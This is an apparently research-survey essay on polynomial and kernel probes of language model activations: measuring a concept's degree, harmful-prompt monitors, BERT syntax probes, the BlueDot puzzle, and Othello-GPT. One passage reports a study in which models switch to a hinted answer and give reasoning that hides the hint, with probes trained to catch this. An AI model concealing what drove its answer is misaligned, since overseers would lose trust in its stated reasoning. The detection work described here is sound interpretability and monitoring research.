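The MLP had about as many parameters as the polynomial. The bilinear probe is a sum of 64 squared weighted sums and, judging by its parameter count, has no linear term. It is therefore not a complete quadratic probe and can do worse than a linear one, as it did on Qwen3. Its good results elsewhere are surprising, because without a linear term it gives *z* and −*z* the same score. Products alone seem to carry much the same information about harmfulness as a single direction does.

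These gains are small, and the five seeds vary the training but not the test prompts. One percentage point of accuracy on this test set is about 17 prompts. The polynomial also did better than the linear probe on three other collections without retraining. On ToxicChat, its recall rose from 78.7% to 82.2% while the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%, which a different choice of threshold could not have achieved on its own. (Accuracy is a poor guide on ToxicChat, because only about 7% of its prompts are toxic.)

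Some kinds of harm benefited much more than the average. At layer 40 of Gemma, accuracy by degree was:

| Kind of prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information about individuals | 69.1% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 67.1% | 68.4% | 71.1% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Sexual content | 80.9% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Harmless | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

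Accuracy on harmless prompts barely changed, so the polynomial didn't catch more harm simply by flagging more prompts overall. For private information, most of the gain came from adding the squares, while for stereotypes it was spread over all the degrees. But the percentages are consistent with these categories having only 81 and 76 prompts, respectively, in which case the gains would be eight and seven prompts. The probe was also trained to detect harm in general. A linear probe trained specifically on requests for private information might do just as well, so these curves don't show each category's degree.

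Accuracy does not always rise with degree, as the row for sexual content shows. Oldfield and colleagues report that neither their polynomials nor their MLPs improved consistently with extra computation, and that scores levelled off when they raised the degree to ten. On the training data, a higher degree should never hurt, because the probe can set the new weights to zero. A drop on held-out data is a sign of overfitting or chance.

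*Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) tested degree in a different setting, training small transformers whose attention layers used polynomials compressed to 256 numbers at every degree. Accuracy on a memory task improved from degree two to degree four and fell at degree six. The paper suggests that the degree-six polynomial was harder to approximate with 256 numbers, or that its extra parameters caused overfitting.

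### The degree of "harmful prompt"

On the test prompts, with a margin of one point in F1, "harmful prompt" has degree one in Gemma and Qwen3 and degree two in gpt-oss and Llama. With a margin of two points, it has degree one in all four models. The two-point results are more trustworthy, because the one-point results depend on which prompts are used. On the validation prompts, a one-point margin gives degree two for Qwen3 and degree one for gpt-oss.

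The validation scores also suggest that the test set understates the benefit of higher degrees. On validation prompts, linear probes scored 95.1 to 97.8, and degree-five probes closed between a quarter and a half of the gap to a perfect score. All the probes scored nine to fourteen points lower on the test set. The test prompts or their labels must differ systematically from the training data, which hides part of any benefit from the extra terms.

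The choice of layer mattered as much as the degree. In Llama-3.2-3B, a linear probe at layer 12 scored 84.62 on the test prompts, slightly more than the degree-five probe at layer 16. Raising the degree to five at layer 12 added only 0.16. The pattern was similar in Gemma, where a linear probe scored 86.86 at layer 40 and 88.03 at layer 32, and a degree-five probe scored 88.50 at layer 40. So most of the apparent nonlinearity at the later layers disappears when the probe is moved a few layers earlier.

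The evidence suggests that "harmful prompt" is close to linear, with a modest nonlinear part that products of activations help to capture. We would expect roughly this if the models have directions for several kinds of harm. A prompt is then harmful if it contains at least one of these kinds. This OR has degree one if each kind is clearly present or absent, but it can need a higher degree when many prompts are borderline.

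A closely related concept, whether a model responds wrongly, has degree two by construction. Lee and Kondor count a response as wrong if the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is the XOR of "the prompt is risky" and "the response is a refusal". Given linear scores for these two properties, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.906, and a probe with one product term reached 0.976.

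### Why a failure at a low degree is weak evidence

If a truncated polynomial of degree *k* does well on held-out data, that is good evidence that the concept's degree is at most *k*. If it does badly, a better polynomial of the same degree may still exist, because the low rank and the frozen weights both restrict which polynomials the probe can learn.

The concept "this activation is longer than average" has degree two, because the squared length is the sum of the squares of all the coordinates. A full quadratic probe can therefore classify it perfectly. In 4,096 dimensions, however, a rank-64 probe can cover only 64 of the 4,096 squares, and its accuracy is about 54% if the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. The fourth powers could then cover another 64 directions, so accuracy would probably rise again at degree four. The resulting curve would make the concept look high-degree,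 even though the probe missed accuracy at degree two only because it had too few squares.

Oldfield and colleagues found little difference between ranks from 32 to 256, so rank probably doesn't seriously limit probes for harmful prompts. At rank one, though, their polynomials often failed to improve on a linear probe. A researcher who tried only rank one might conclude that the concept was linear.

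Freezing causes problems even in one dimension. Suppose a layer stores how many of four bits are on, centred so that *z* runs from −2 to 2, and all five values are equally common. "Exactly three are on" is true only at *z* = 1. This concept has degree two, since ½ − (*z* − 1)² is positive at *z* = 1 and negative at the other four values.

Minimising cross-entropy with a linear probe gives a score of about 0.73*z* − 1.69. If we freeze this and add λ*z*², the score at *z* = 1 is positive only if λ is above 0.96, while the score at *z* = 2 is negative only if λ is below 0.06. No value of λ works, so accuracy stays at 80%, the same as for a probe that always answers no. (AUC is more forgiving here. With a suitable negative λ, *z* = 1 gets the highest score of the five, and only the threshold is wrong.)

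Freezing also makes the result depend on the origin of the coordinates. If the activations shift by a constant, (*u* · *z*)² becomes a square plus a linear term and a constant, and the probe can compensate only if its lower-degree weights are free to change. For this reason, Lee and Kondor's version of the low-rank probe includes every term of lower degree and fits them all together.

Finally, fitting a low-rank probe isn't a convex problem, because the λs multiply powers of the *u*s. Unlike with a linear probe, training isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, so a poor score might come from a bad initialization rather than a limit of the probe.

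None of this matters much for a monitor, which only has to catch harmful prompts cheaply. To measure degree, one should instead refit all the weights at each degree, raise the rank until the score stops improving, and try several random starts. It would also help to compare a degree-three probe with a degree-two probe that has twice as many squares. The two have about the same number of parameters, so an advantage for the cubes would be due to the degree rather than the size of the probe. (Kernels offer another route, which includes every product without listing any of them.)

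### Which pairs of coordinates matter

A linear probe's score is easy to break down, since coordinate *i* contributes *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. The quadratic part of a polynomial probe allows the same for pairs. Expanding the squares shows that coordinates *i* and *j* together contribute

2(λ₁*u*₁ᵢ*u*₁ⱼ + λ₂*u*₂ᵢ*u*₂ⱼ + … + λ_R*u*_Rᵢ*u*_Rⱼ) *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ

No such formula exists for an MLP, whose hidden units mix all the coordinates before the nonlinear step.

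Oldfield and colleagues tried this on a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. At layer 40 of Gemma, the degree-two score was 18.11, far on the harmful side. The pairs of coordinates that contributed most were 4830 with 2483 and 4830 with 4916, which each added 0.005. The pair of 4830 and 1960 lowered the score by 0.002.

These numbers describe exactly what the probe computed, but they explain very little. Of more than 14 million pairs, the largest contributes about 1/3,600 of the total score. The paper acknowledges that the combinations are dense and hard to read. Nobody knows what coordinate 4830 stands for. The pairs also depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the activations would produce a different list from the same polynomial.

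One can rewrite a rank-64 quadratic as a shorter list of at most 64 squares along perpendicular directions, which rotate with the activations. A researcher could then look at which texts score highly along each direction. Oldfield and colleagues suggest using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A product of two features could be readable if both features are.

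*PolySAE*, by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, adds products of features to the autoencoder itself, in the step that rebuilds the activation. In their example, an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't distinguish "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee" appearing together unless it has a separate feature for the company. A product term lets the combination contribute something that neither feature contributes separately.

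## Kernel probes: nonlinearity without listing the terms

Unlike a low-rank probe, which saves parameters by ruling out most polynomials, a kernel probe allows all of them. Its size depends on the number of training examples instead of the number of products.

### Comparing activations instead of multiplying coordinates

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two activations are. For two activations with two coordinates each, *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂) and *y* = (*y*₁, *y*₂), the polynomial kernel of degree two is

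*K*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y* + *c*)² = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + *c*)²

where the researcher chooses the constant *c*, which is zero or more. Multiplying out the square gives

*x*₁²*y*₁² + *x*₂²*y*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*y*₁*y*₂ + 2*c* *x*₁*y*₁ + 2*c* *x*₂*y*₂ + *c*²

Each term is something computed from *x* times the same thing computed from *y*. The kernel is therefore the dot product of two longer lists, φ(*x*) and φ(*y*), where

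φ(*x*) = (*x*₁², *x*₂², √2 *x*₁*x*₂, √(2*c*) *x*₁, √(2*c*) *x*₂, *c*)

Apart from the constant factors, these are the six monomials of a quadratic probe. If *x* = (1, 2), *y* = (3, 1) and *c* = 1, the kernel is (5 + 1)² = 36, and the six terms are 9, 4, 12, 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 36. With 4,096 coordinates and degree five, φ(*x*) would have 9.6 quadrillion entries, but computing the kernel still takes only the dot product of *x* and *y*, one addition and a fifth power.

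To use this in a probe, suppose that training penalises the squared length of the list of weights on φ(*x*). Any part of that list at right angles to φ for every training example would leave the training scores unchanged and only add to the penalty. The best weights are therefore a combination of the training examples' own φ lists, and with training activations *t*₁, …, *t*_N the score becomes

score(*x*) = *b* + α₁*K*(*t*₁, *x*) + α₂*K*(*t*₂, *x*) + … + α_N*K*(*t*_N, *x*)

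This is the kernel trick. The probe has one α per training example and never computes φ. Fitting the αs is a convex problem, unlike fitting a low-rank probe.

XOR shows how the products emerge. Write the bits as ±1, take the four possible inputs as training examples, and set α to +1 for the two true ones and −1 for the two false ones. The score is

(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *c*)² + (−*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *c*)² − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *c*)² − (−*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *c*)² = −8*x*₁*x*₂

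which is positive exactly when the bits differ. Everything except the one useful product cancels. Without the squares, the same sum is zero for every input.

### What the constant *c* does

The constant sets the balance between low and high degrees. At degree three, for example, the kernel is

(*x* · *y*)³ + 3*c*(*x* · *y*)² + 3*c*²(*x* · *y*) + *c*³

so a larger *c* strengthens the lower-degree parts. It also makes them cheaper under the penalty. In the quadratic case, adding *x*₁² to the score costs 1, while adding *x*₁ costs 1/(2*c*).

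If *c* is zero, only products of exactly *k* coordinates remain. Like the bilinear probe for harmful prompts, a quadratic probe then has no linear term, and it can fail on concepts that a linear probe detects perfectly. A small positive *c* can be almost as bad. If the dot products between activations are around 10,000 and *c* is 1, the quadratic part of the kernel is 100,000,000 and the linear part is 20,000, so it makes sense to rescale the activations first or to try values of *c* on the scale of the dot products.

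### The Gaussian kernel has no single degree

The most popular nonlinear kernel is the Gaussian or RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−|*x* − *y*|²/2σ²), which depends only on the distance between two activations. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. Expanding the exponential gives

exp(−|*x*|²/2σ²) × exp(−|*y*|²/2σ²) × [1 + (*x* · *y*)/σ² + (*x* · *y*)²/2σ⁴ + (*x* · *y*)³/6σ⁶ + …]

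The bracket contains terms of every degree. A larger σ shifts weight towards the low-degree terms but never removes the others, and with a small enough σ the probe can fit any labels on any set of distinct activations. High accuracy on held-out data therefore shows that the information is present, but not what its degree is. A Gaussian probe is still useful for estimating the ceiling of the accuracy-by-degree curve.

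### Recovering syntax trees from BERT

An early test of kernels on a language model concerned grammar. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", "the" links to "dog", and "dog" and "cat" both link to "chased", so "the" and "cat" are three links apart. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) learns a matrix *B* that makes the distance |*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ| between two words' transformed activations close to the number of links between them. An algorithm then joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and the attachment score is the percentage of true links that this tree contains.

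White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the distance with one based on a kernel. For *u* = *Bh*ᵢ and *v* = *Bh*ⱼ, the squared distance becomes *K*(*u*, *u*) − 2*K*(*u*, *v*) + *K*(*v*, *v*). The only matrix to learn is still *B*, so every version has the same number of parameters, which avoids the usual complaint that a nonlinear probe wins by being bigger. They tested multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages, with up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages. The attachment scores were:

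| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 60.99 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 62.77 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 63.08 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 71.87 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 56.96 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 61.67 |

The Gaussian kernel beat the linear probe in all six languages, and each difference was statistically significant. The polynomial kernel beat it only in English and Tamil. (A fourth option, the sigmoid kernel, was worse than the linear probe everywhere.)

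The polynomial kernel's losses are odd, because it should be able to imitate the linear probe. At degree two, the squared distance works out as

|*u*|⁴ + |*v*|⁴ − 2(*u* · *v*)² + 2*c*|*u* − *v*|²

If *c* is large and *B* is scaled down to match, the last term dominates, and that term is the linear probe's squared distance times a constant. The polynomial family therefore contains probes arbitrarily close to the best linear one, yet in Basque the polynomial probe scored eight points lower than the linear probe. Either *c* was too small, or gradient descent found a poor *B* (this problem isn't convex), or the probe overfitted. White and colleagues don't report the degree or the value of *c*, so it is hard to tell which.

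The difference between Basque and Tamil in these scores may come entirely from how the probes were fitted, so measuring degree from them could wrongly suggest that syntax is linear in Basque and nonlinear in Tamil. When a richer family of probes scores worse, the measured degree depends on the optimiser and the penalty as well as on the layer.

The ranking of kernels can also reverse. *Exploring Kernel Functions in the Softmax Layer for Contextual Word Classification* (2019) compared kernels in the output layer of a language model, again with the same number of parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 46.8 with the linear kernel, 47.3 with a polynomial one and 284.9 with the Gaussian.

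### Is syntax nonlinear, then?

White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. Their formula for the Gaussian distance doesn't support this. The squared distance is

2 − 2 exp(−|*u* − *v*|²/2σ²)

which always rises when the linear distance |*u* − *v*| rises. The tree-building algorithm uses only the order of the distances, from smallest to largest. For any given *B*, the Gaussian probe and the linear probe therefore produce the same tree. If one took the *B* from the Gaussian probe for Tamil and used it in a linear probe, the score would be 56.96.

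So the gain must come from training, which finds a better *B* with the Gaussian distance, probably because this distance can never exceed √2. Once two words are well separated, moving them further apart barely changes the training loss, so training concentrates on pairs that are close together. Those are the pairs that matter for the attachment score. The linear probe, by contrast, also has to get distances of five or ten links right. White and colleagues use this focus on nearby words to explain why the Gaussian kernel did less well on their other measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

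White and colleagues attribute the gain to the Gaussian kernel's resemblance to BERT's attention mechanism. An attention head weights word *j* for word *i* in proportion to exp(*k* · *q*/√*d*), where *k* and *q* are linear transformations of the two activations and *d* is the number of entries in *k*. If *u* and *v* have length 1, then |*u* − *v*|² = 2 − 2*u* · *v*, and the Gaussian kernel is proportional to exp(*u* · *v*/σ²), which has the same form. But attention uses two different matrices for *k* and *q*, and the vectors need not have length 1. The activations also came from BERT's final layer, which isn't an input to any attention head. White and colleagues reply that each layer makes only small changes, so the final layer should resemble earlier ones. The resemblance between the kernel and attention may be real, but it isn't needed to explain the scores. A direct test would be to train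 a linear probe with a loss that emphasises nearby words and see whether the Gaussian advantage disappears.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, report that they couldn't reproduce the original probes. They built simpler ones that apply a nonlinear function to each word's transformed activation and then take ordinary distances. On English text, their Gaussian version scored 69.71 at BERT's last layer, against 66.65 for the linear probe. In the larger BERT model, it scored only 60.77 against 60.10. The argument about identical trees doesn't apply to this design, so the three-point gain could reflect real nonlinearity, but the evidence comes from one language and mostly from one model. Their formula for the Gaussian version turns each word into a single number, which would place all the words on a line and make every predicted tree a chain, so the code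 presumably applies the function to each coordinate separately.

### Recursive feature machines

Kernels remove the computing cost of high-degree probes but not their need for data. A quadratic kernel probe still chooses among all the products, and nothing in the kernel favours the few that matter. A recursive feature machine (RFM) deals with this by learning which directions to pay attention to. It uses a kernel with an adjustable matrix *M*, such as

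*K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−√((*x* − *y*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *y*))/*L*)

where *L* is a width like σ. Training repeats two steps, usually around ten times:

1. Fit a kernel probe with the current *M*, starting from the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at each training activation, multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and make the average of these matrices the new *M*.

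The gradient points in the direction the score changes fastest, so the new *M* stretches the directions that affect the score and shrinks the rest. For the XOR score −8*x*₁*x*₂, the gradient is (−8*x*₂, −8*x*₁), and the average over the four inputs puts equal weight on the two bits and none on any other coordinate. The number of directions in *M* can differ from the degree. For example, "exactly two of six bits are on" has degree two but depends on a single direction, the sum of the bits.

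UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes how a team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan applied RFMs to large language models. The team located 512 concepts, including fears and places, and changed the models' output by strengthening or weakening these concepts. They needed fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find and steer a concept.

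The team also built detectors for harmful requests, toxic messages and untruthful answers. They fitted a probe at every layer and trained a second model to combine the results. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B):

| Probe at each layer | Layers combined by | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | best layer only | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.888 | 0.762 |
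| RFM | best layer only | 0.800 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.772 |
| Linear regression | linear regression | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.892 | 0.797 |
| RFM | linear regression | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.894 | 0.802 |
| RFM | RFM | 0.747 | 0.726 | 0.881 | 0.785 |

Combining layers raised the average for linear probes by 0.035. Replacing linear regression with an RFM added only 0.010 at a single layer and 0.005 with all layers combined, and on ToxicChat it lowered performance in both cases.

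Even the 0.005 isn't evidence of nonlinear encoding. When linear regression combines the layers, the RFM only supplies one direction per layer, the one with the most weight in *M*, and the detector adds up the activations' components along these directions. The best detector on average is therefore a linear probe on all the layers together, with weights chosen by a nonlinear method. The fully nonlinear version in the last row did better only on ToxicChat.

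A later application tests nonlinearity more fairly, because it uses one layer at a time and takes the RFM's own score. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer and gave reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the last layer's activation, taken either before or after the model wrote its reasoning, to distinguish these cases from those where the model would have chosen the same answer without the hint.

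Across 36 combinations of model, question set and type of hint, the RFM did at least as well as a linear probe in most cases. Its advantage was clearest before the reasoning began. Afterwards, the RFM was better for Qwen and Gemma, but linear probes were better for Llama, another case where the more flexible probe did worse. Curvature alone may not explain the RFM's gains. The RFM had 18 combinations of settings to choose from, while the linear probe had five. More importantly, the RFM learns *M* and the linear probe doesn't. Even if curvature did explain the gains, we couldn't infer the degree from them, because this kernel, like the Gaussian, isn't a polynomial.

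### Getting a degree from kernel probes

To measure degree with kernels, one can fit a probe with the kernel (*x* · *y* + *c*)ᵏ for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plot held-out accuracy against degree. Each degree requires tuning *c* and the penalty strength separately on validation data.

A more careful version builds the kernel as a weighted sum,

*K*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁(*x* · *y*) + *w*₂(*x* · *y*)² + … + *w*ₖ(*x* · *y*)ᵏ

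with no negative weights. If the search includes *w*ₖ = 0 and every setting tried at degree *k* − 1, the best validation score can never fall as the degree rises. That rules out results like the Basque one on the validation data, though the test score can still drop slightly by chance.

The same approach works with a learned *M*. Replacing *x* · *y* with *x*ᵀ*My* only rotates and stretches the activations, so the probe's degree is still at most *k*. The published comparisons don't separate the benefit of choosing good directions from the benefit of nonlinearity, but comparing RFMs that use polynomial kernels of degree one, two and three would.

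Memory limits the number of examples, since the standard method stores a kernel value for every pair of examples. For the 86,800 training prompts in WildGuardMix, that is 7.5 billion numbers, or about 60 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For larger datasets, one can approximate the full table of kernel values from a random sample of the examples.

*ProKeR* (2025) comes close to such a measurement in computer vision. It adapted a vision-language model to 11 image-classification datasets with 16 labelled images per class. Average accuracy was 72.34% with the linear kernel *x* · *y*, 76.61% with the quadratic kernel (*x* · *y*)² and 76.75% with the Gaussian kernel. If the Gaussian accuracy is the ceiling, two is the lowest degree that comes within one percentage point of it, and the quadratic kernel achieves almost all of the possible gain over the linear one.

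However, the same comparison includes the Epanechnikov kernel, ¾(1 − |*x* − *y*|²), which reached 74.43%. This expands to a constant, a linear part and the squared lengths of *x* and *y*. If all the activations have the same length, as is common for this type of model, a probe with this kernel is linear, yet it closes nearly half of the gap between the linear kernel and the Gaussian. The plain linear kernel, *x* · *y*, differs in that it has no constant term and its penalty is on a different scale. Part of the apparent gain from degree one to degree two may therefore be due to a poorly tuned linear probe.

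## Two concepts of degree two, taken apart

In most of the trained networks described so far, adding product terms to a linear probe gained only a few points, and better tuning might explain some of that gain. The effect is clearer in two small networks. In each, a linear probe predicts a concept little better than chance, an MLP probe predicts it almost perfectly, and a quadratic polynomial accounts for the difference.

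### A classifier with one hidden concept

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* gave entrants a small text classifier. A frozen language model turns each text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network uses them to predict eight concepts: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. At one layer, the network represents seven of the concepts as one direction each. Entrants had to find the eighth concept and describe its geometry.

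That layer has 64 coordinates and comes after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. One solver trained a linear probe and an MLP probe for each concept. For seven concepts, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP 0.987.

The solver first checked whether "country" was a combination of two other labels, such as "food XOR person". Such a combination could be nonlinear even if every other concept had a clean direction. Across all 21 pairs and the operations AND, OR and XOR, the best match agreed with the country label only 51.2% of the time, so the nonlinearity had to come from the geometry of the representation.

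Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was 49.5% accurate. This shows only that the two classes have almost the same average, as they would if one surrounded the other. The solver concluded that the country texts have no common centre, which doesn't follow. The length of the activation did better, with an AUC of 0.79, and texts that mention a country had shorter activations. Distance from the centre therefore carried some of the information, though perhaps not equally in every direction.

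A quadratic probe can weight the directions differently. Its AUC was 0.86 with the first two principal components, 0.973 with eight (45 coefficients), and 0.99 with about twelve, which is as good as the MLP. "Country" therefore has degree two at this layer, with a margin of 0.01.

### Reading a shape from eigenvalues

The 45 coefficients are hard to interpret one by one, but one can rewrite the probe's score as

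score = *z*ᵀ*Az* + *w* · *z* + *b*

where *A* is a symmetric table with a row and a column for each coordinate. The coefficient of *z*ᵢ² goes on the diagonal, and the coefficient of *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ is split equally between row *i*, column *j* and row *j*, column *i*. Diagonalizing *A* means finding perpendicular axes *q*₁, *q*₂, … along which the cross terms disappear:

*z*ᵀ*Az* = λ₁(*q*₁ · *z*)² + λ₂(*q*₂ · *z*)² + …

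The λs are the eigenvalues of *A*. For the product *xy*, for example, the axes are the two diagonals of the square and the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, because

*xy* = ½((*x* + *y*)/√2)² − ½((*x* − *y*)/√2)²

The signs of the eigenvalues give the general shape of the boundary:

| Eigenvalues | Boundary | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| All of one sign | A closed surface, such as an ellipse | Points inside a circle |
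| Some positive, some negative | A hyperbola or its equivalent in more dimensions | XOR, as the product *xy* |
| One large, the rest near zero | Two parallel flat surfaces | Exactly two bits are on |

In the last case, a linear term along another axis bends the boundary into a parabola. An invertible linear change of coordinates can alter every coefficient and the sizes of the eigenvalues, but not how many eigenvalues are positive and how many are negative. These counts, like the degree, therefore don't depend on the choice of axes.

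However, the data may not determine the shape of the fitted polynomial. Both −*xy* and 2 − (*x* + *y*)² have the right sign on all four points of XOR, but the first has eigenvalues of both signs, while the second has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

For "country", the eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The only positive one is less than a tenth the size of the largest in magnitude, −8.47, so it is probably noise. The largest is more than three times the size of the next. Because it is negative, the score falls as an activation moves away from the middle along its axis in either direction. Texts that mention a country lie near the middle, and the others lie on both sides. Position along this axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for the full quadratic probe.

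The solver then compared the axis with the directions of the seven linear probes. The axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the "food" direction, an angle of about 29°, and no other concept exceeded 0.39 in absolute value. Finally, the solver projected each activation onto the food direction alone and squared the result. This squared projection predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, which is the most convincing figure in the analysis because the food probe was trained without country labels.

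### How one axis carries two concepts

The side of the axis on which a text falls gives the answer for food, and its distance from the middle gives the answer for country. With positions chosen for illustration:

| Position *p* | Mentions food (*p* > 0) | Mentions a country (4 − *p*² > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

Four positions are enough to record two independent answers. Food changes once along the axis and has degree one, while country changes twice and has degree two. As with XOR, every linear score for country has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

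The concepts were independent in the data. Among 1,500 texts, each of the four combinations of food and country occurred between 365 and 386 times. If most texts about food had also mentioned a country, a linear probe could have used the overlap.

One axis is a slight simplification. Another solver trained a probe that first compressed the activation to a few learned dimensions. The probe was 94.7% accurate with one dimension and 97.3% accurate with two, which matched a probe on all 64 coordinates. In the plane of those two dimensions, the country texts fill an elliptical region in the middle. That fits the second eigenvalue, −2.58, which has the same sign as the first. The angle around the centre predicts food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy but does not predict country.

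The same solver was used to test whether the network uses this distance. Moving texts without a country towards the centre, while leaving the other 62 dimensions alone, changed the network's answer for country in 82.1% of cases. Moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in only about 1% of cases.

### Was the encoding planted?

BlueDot almost certainly built this encoding of "country" on purpose. It contrasts its model with most neural networks but does not explain how it produced the encoding. The layers are suggestive, though. Linear probes for "country" are 99% accurate one layer before the puzzle layer and 96% accurate one layer after it, but only 43% accurate at the puzzle layer. Just before the ReLU, 53 of the 64 coordinates are negative for nearly every text. A linear probe is 98.1% accurate on those 53 and 47.6% accurate on the other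 11. The ReLU sets the 53 to zero, which erases the linear copy and leaves the one based on distance.

Attempts to train similar networks support the same conclusion. One entrant trained a similar network to predict the eight labels, restricting part of the layer to a chosen shape but not penalizing linear readability. A linear probe for "country" then had an AUC of 0.9996. Another entrant trained the network to make a linear classifier fail while still predicting the labels. The linear AUC fell to 0.519, while an MLP probe scored 0.974.

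Sixty-four dimensions are more than enough to give eight concepts separate directions, so a shortage of directions, which one solver suggested, doesn't explain why the network made concepts share them. The puzzle shows that a network can store and use a concept encoded this way, but not how often ordinary training produces such an encoding.

Entrants also had to design a stranger encoding of their own, and one of these shows that a complicated design can still have a low degree. Three other concepts form an address that selects one of eight coordinates. The selected coordinate holds the answer for country, a partner coordinate holds the opposite value, and the rest stay neutral. A linear probe was 63.6% accurate and a quadratic probe about 99%, although recovering the answer seems to require multiplying three address bits by the content. The quadratic probe probably succeeds because of the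 pairing. The difference between two partners gives the answer up to a sign, and if one address bit determines that sign for every pair, multiplying that bit by the sum of the differences recovers the answer.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

The second case arose in ordinary training. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own and flips them, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was trained to predict a legal next move from only the list of moves so far, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

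To find out whether the network represented the state of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time and the best MLP probe 1.7%. On an untrained network, the MLP probe's error never fell below 25%, so its low error on the trained network depended on what that network had learned. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

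The linear result was even weaker than it looks. On average about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on about 27% of squares. Garg (2026) adds a stricter baseline in *How High Is 0.6?*. A predictor that knows which player placed each disc, but ignores all flips, is 80% accurate. A linear probe for colour is 74% accurate, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips.

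The explanation began when Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another after odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse after even-numbered moves. He trained separate linear probes on positions after odd and even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites because the network represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

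Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed this with one linear probe for all positions. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

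### Why colour has degree two

Let *o* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is

colour = *o* × *t*

| Whose disc | *o* | Who moves next | *t* | *o* × *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mover's | +1 | Black | +1 | +1 | black |
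| The mover's | +1 | White | −1 | −1 | white |
| The opponent's | −1 | Black | +1 | −1 | white |
| The opponent's | −1 | White | −1 | +1 | black |

A disc is black when *o* and *t* agree. This is the negation of XOR, so colour has degree two in these two features. Setting *o* to 0 for an empty square extends this to the whole board, since a square is then black when *o* × *t* > ½. On odd-numbered moves alone, *t* is constant and colour has degree one, which is why Nanda's separate probes worked.

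The published comparisons used linear and MLP probes, so the degree in activations has to be inferred. It is more than one, because the linear probe fails, and it is at most two if weighted sums of the coordinates recover both *o* and *t*. There is direct evidence for *o* but only indirect evidence for *t*. Some attention heads switch between odd and even moves, and an MLP could hardly identify colours with 98.7% accuracy without information about the turn.

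A quadratic probe could have revealed the explanation sooner. If both features have directions, the matrix *A* for a square should have two large eigenvalues of opposite sign, as XOR does, and the probe's quadratic part should factor into a product of two weighted sums. One of these sums would be the same for all 64 squares while the other varied, strongly suggesting that every colour depended on one shared fact about the game.

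### A nonlinear code or the wrong concept?

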